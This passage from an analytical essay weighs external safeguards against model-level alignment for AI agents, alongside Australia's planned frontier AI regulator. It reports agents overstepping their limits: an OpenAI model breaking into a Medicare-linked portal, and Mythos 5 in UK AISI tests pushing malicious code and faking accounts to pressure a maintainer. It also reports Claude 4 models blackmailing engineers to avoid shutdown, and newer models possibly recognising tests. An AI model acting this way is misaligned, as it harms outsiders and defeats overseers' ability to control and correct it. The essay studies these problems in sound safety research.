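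On 10 November Albanese went further and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. These companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September, after OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had broken into a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) placed the announcement in the context of wider unease about hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhu's documented connection with these proposals is at most indirect,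 through CSIRO's work with the institute.

The sharpest criticism of the plan is close to Zhu's own view. Chetan Arora, who works on requirements for AI agents at Monash University, welcomed the plan in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) but called it "only half the job". He argued that incident reports arrive after the harm, and that the Medicare breach began as a failure of permissions, because an agent with a vague goal and no firm stopping condition improvised when it was denied access. Arora wants every deployed agent to have a written boundary that states what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. The boundary would also require the agent to stop and report back when a system denies it access. He also wants developers to justify a powerful agent's autonomy before release, which he compares to a safety case.

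Arora's rule about denied access might have helped with Medicare, but it would not have stopped the gym agent, because the booking system never denied it anything. A written boundary that ruled out changes to other people's bookings might have stopped it. For a personal assistant, it is not obvious whether that boundary should be written by Andrew, the makers of OpenClaw or Anthropic, which Engadget identifies as the company behind the agent.

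## Where Zhu and those who put the model first disagree

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Zhu, and one of the fullest cases for putting the model first came out a year before his August 2026 article. The two positions overlap, since Zhu wants aligned models and many people who work on alignment want safeguards around them. They disagree about which will matter more when a very capable agent gets the chance to do serious harm.

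### Safe motives, safe use, or both

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can test an AI on safe inputs, where it cannot get away with misbehaving, and correct it. They can't safely test it on dangerous inputs, because a failed test might itself be the catastrophe, so they have to rely on good behaviour carrying over from situations they have tested to ones they have not. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in controlling an AI's motives.

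Carlsmith breaks the work into four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does. Second, they make sure it isn't faking good behaviour to mislead them. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over between safe settings until they have good reason to trust it on dangerous inputs. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue on those inputs. Carlsmith thinks the first three steps need significant scientific progress, and he doesn't call the four steps together a solution.

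Carlsmith expects the fourth step to be comparatively easy. This seems to contradict Zhu's argument from King Midas that people always leave something out, but Carlsmith's instructions only have to exclude rogue behaviour, while those of Zhu's firm owner have to convey everything she cares about. An AI could avoid all rogue behaviour and still empty her payroll account to pay a supplier on time.

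Carlsmith also allows for safeguards outside the model, and treats limits on an AI's options as a companion subject. A good limit makes a dangerous input safe by removing the AI's chance of succeeding at harm. The case for putting the model first rests on the dangerous inputs that remain, where only the AI's motives prevent harm.

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's in London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, take nearly the opposite view. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". In a self-driving car, they argue, engineers treat the AI as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. As AI takes over more of a system, designers tend to rely on training the model instead. They think this is a mistake, because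 training has to suppress a huge number of individually rare defects. They accept that the outside check may itself need AI, provided it differs from the AI it is checking.

This position is the closest to Zhu's, but his is milder because he would keep working on alignment. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard superintelligence as remote and long-term existential risk as a distraction. They expect the urgent harms to come from moderately capable AI acting with people. Nine months after they presented the paper, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, which makes that forecast look less certain.

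Qinghua Lu, Zhu's colleague at CSIRO, and Yoshua Bengio combine the two approaches in a paper written without Zhu. When Lu and Bengio attribute a failure to the model or to the system, they mean only that it lies mainly there. Their design surrounds an agent with permission checks, independent verification and monitoring, and uses Bengio's Scientist AI as the supervisory model.

Scientist AI is built around a forecasting model called the Predictor. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The surrounding software compares those estimates with limits that people have set, then allows the patch, requires further checks or a person's approval, or blocks it.

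Bengio hopes two features of the Predictor's training will keep it honest. The training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts, so it should not learn to slant them to get a particular result. The Predictor also learns to treat statements as evidence of what people said. If a company announces that its product is safe, the Predictor records the announcement as something the company said and assesses the product's safety separately.

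Scientist AI is an outer safeguard for the agent, but it is also a trained model, so someone must be confident that its training worked. A system approach that relies on supervisory models therefore still needs at least one trustworthy model. The design seems to depend on honest prediction being easier to train than good conduct. Lu and Bengio describe the design but don't report a trial of it.

### Whether safeguards fail together

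Zhu's defence in depth works only if the safeguards fail on different occasions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same action in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each still misses 10% overall, but a common cause, such as a forged document that all three rely on, makes them all fail together in 5% of cases, then about 5% of harmful actions get through, or about fifty times as many.

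A fourth safeguard that relies on the same document would leave that 5% untouched, however good it was otherwise. One that missed half of all cases, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to about 2.5%. Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to research in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, arguing that a less reliable technique often deserves priority if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

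Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, from training on human ratings to Scientist AI, against seven conditions that might make them fail. These include a sudden jump in capability and developers' refusal to accept the "safety tax", the money or performance they give up for safety. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though the overlap varies notably. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and other outer safeguards, which they consider promising because these work so differently from alignment techniques. That is mildly encouraging for Zhu, but the safety tax applies to his safeguards too. A firm in a hurry may drop the supervisory model, shorten the testing and stop reading the logs at the same time.

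Two common causes, each able to defeat more than one safeguard, appeared in 2026. In Anthropic's incident, the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to conclude that its targets were simulated would probably also have kept Anthropic's monitor from flagging the attack. The other cause was a decision by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. To measure everything a model can do, it deliberately ran its tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. That decision removed two safeguards at once, and in July agents in those tests acted against real people.

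Developers could settle much of this question by running all their safeguards on the same large set of harmful actions and counting how often the safeguards miss the same action. If these shared misses are about as rare as the separate miss rates would predict if the safeguards failed independently, Zhu's layers multiply protection. If they are far more common, extra layers add much less protection than the separate rates suggest. The set would need many unfamiliar cases, more than any single company or country sees. Lu and Bengio want countries to collect evidence in a common form and pool it, with protections for privacy and trade secrets.

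### Whether good training carries over to new situations

The best evidence for the model-first side comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training to stop this. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

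Then they tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on these brought misconduct down to about 1%, using one twenty-eighth of the text needed to reach that level with examples resembling the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader set of checks. Models trained on imitations of the test had improved on the test but still misbehaved in situations far from it. Separately, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

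Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, add a reason to expect faster progress. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public tests, and Zhu worries most about failures nobody has listed.

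Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, is much less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The British incident suggests what this can look like in practice.

UK AISI had given agents two hacking challenges in a simulated network. In 122 runs, it found 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet, according to the official report that Willison quotes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It kept pressing after somebody had identified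 the code as harmful. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no resulting harm.

The institute then replayed that case with simulated responses from the internet. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

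Five other models also attacked frequently after the same edits, although they too said when asked that attacking would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack frequently. To see how widespread the behaviour was, the researchers built 100 other simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
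|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models look far better, but they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it got were fabricated, so it may not have believed that anybody could be hurt.

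These results are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who say they applied their methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, presumably including Mythos 5. Their tests present the model with an obvious moral choice, which a long hacking task does not, and in many of the attacks the models never considered real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its objectives in training that rewards it for doing so.

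A decisive test would use long technical tasks that the newer models do not recognise as tests. If the models still did not attack outsiders, the training would have carried over. If attacks rose back towards the level of Mythos 5, Zhu would have strong grounds for refusing to rely on the training. Even if the models passed, the test would not settle Carlsmith's hardest case, because nobody can safely run it on a dangerous input.

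### Whether limits hold as agents improve

Some good evidence supports Bloomfield and Rushby's outside checks. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies symbolic guardrails, which are fixed software rules that block a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. In one benchmark, an airline's AI agent could wrongly cancel a flight the customer had already taken because the rule against it existed only in the agent's instructions, though a few lines of software can enforce that rule by checking the date.

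Hong's team, at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 85% stated their requirements too vaguely to verify. The team then took three benchmarks with verifiable requirements, covering customer service, a car assistant and medical records. Software rules could enforce 74% of their requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple, lightweight checks. When the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks. Software guardrails eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more, perhaps because being blocked prompted them to try another way.

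A better model also helped. On one of the benchmarks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%. But for an airline or a hospital, a lower rate is less useful than knowing that a particular action cannot happen.

The 74% probably overstates how well the method works, since it comes from the minority of benchmarks that had clear written rules. All three benchmarks also involve agents with a fixed job and a short list of tools. Nobody could write such a list for a general assistant like the one that booked Andrew's gym classes. The remaining 26% of requirements need some kind of judgement.

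Predictive guardrails are meant to supply that judgement by forecasting an action's consequences, as the Predictor does in Scientist AI. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could take a forecast as advice, and agents whose actions a forecast could block. They tested four models on office-style digital work and simulated household tasks.

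On the digital work, the binding check raised all four models' scores for following safety rules by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. Forecasts given only as advice made two of the models slightly worse. On the household tasks, the binding check raised the share of jobs done successfully and safely from 20% to 33% for one model, but the other three did slightly or much worse. It also used more than six times as much text processing on the digital work and about three times as much on the household tasks.

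The forecasts were less reliable for events further in the future. More surprisingly, some of the safety gains remained when the researchers deliberately corrupted the forecasts. This suggests that part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider, regardless of what the forecast contains. The results support Lu and Bengio's choice to have the surrounding software enforce a prediction instead of offering it to the agent as advice. They don't refute Scientist AI, because Zhao and colleagues used ordinary language models as forecasters.

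Neither study tested its guardrails against an agent that was trying to defeat them. The main objection to outer safeguards is that a sufficiently capable agent may mislead the people and programs that oversee it. Lu and Bengio respond by adding a monitor that watches through a one-way channel and reports separately, so the agent cannot see or influence it.

In the British tests, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of obstacles such as a puzzle that new users had to solve before opening an account. Such obstacles restrain an agent only until it is capable enough to get past them. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate of attacks rose from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra.

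Greater capability threatens model-level alignment too. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay about the training of Anthropic's models, describes today's alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, it will be harder for developers to choose good training examples and for supervisors to judge an action.

Researchers could test whether limits hold by running successive generations of agents against the same safeguards, on tasks where bypassing a safeguard helps the agent succeed. If stronger agents got through no more often than weaker ones, Zhu's layers would offer lasting protection. If the rate rose steadily, the layers would offer only temporary protection, and the model-first side would be right that safety must eventually come from the model itself.

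### Who should control the supervision

The best argument for Zhu's idea of local control over supervisory AI is that organisations and countries know things the developer does not. A hospital knows which doctor may change a prescription, and a bank knows who may approve a transfer. Hugging Face saw the drawback of relying on developers' controls when the leading models' guardrails blocked its requests for help investigating an attack. A supervisory model from a different supplier is also less likely to have the same blind spots as the agent it supervises.

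The developer, however, can see much more of the model. Järviniemi and colleagues had unusually good access, including the models' full written reasoning, and they say they could not have understood the incident without it. But they could not establish with high confidence what had caused the behaviour, because they lacked information about how the developers had trained the models. An ordinary customer usually has less information about a model than a government institute does.

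The developer's advantage may also be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a supervisor who reads only the text may miss more. Anthropic's answer is to monitor the model's internal activity. A department in Canberra that rents a model over the internet can't do that unless the developer lets it.

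Neither national control nor the developer's access has guaranteed good supervision so far. UK AISI is a national body, and its agents were active against outsiders from 25 July until its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing old records.

The two kinds of control could be combined. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to provide interfaces that let the people who bear the risk obtain safety evidence and connect their own checks. A bank could then decide which payments need approval, and the developer could warn it when the model's internal activity suggests deception. This seems better than giving either side sole control, although the bank would still have to trust the developer to pass on every warning.

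To test how far that trust is justified, researchers could give the same agent's actions to a local supervisor that knows the organisation's rules and to a developer's supervisor that can inspect the model's internal activity, then count what each one misses and what it wrongly blocks. If the developer's supervisor added little, a country could run its own supervision with little loss of safety. If it caught serious cases that the local supervisor missed, Australia would need a legal right to information about the model's internal activity more than a supervisory model of its own.
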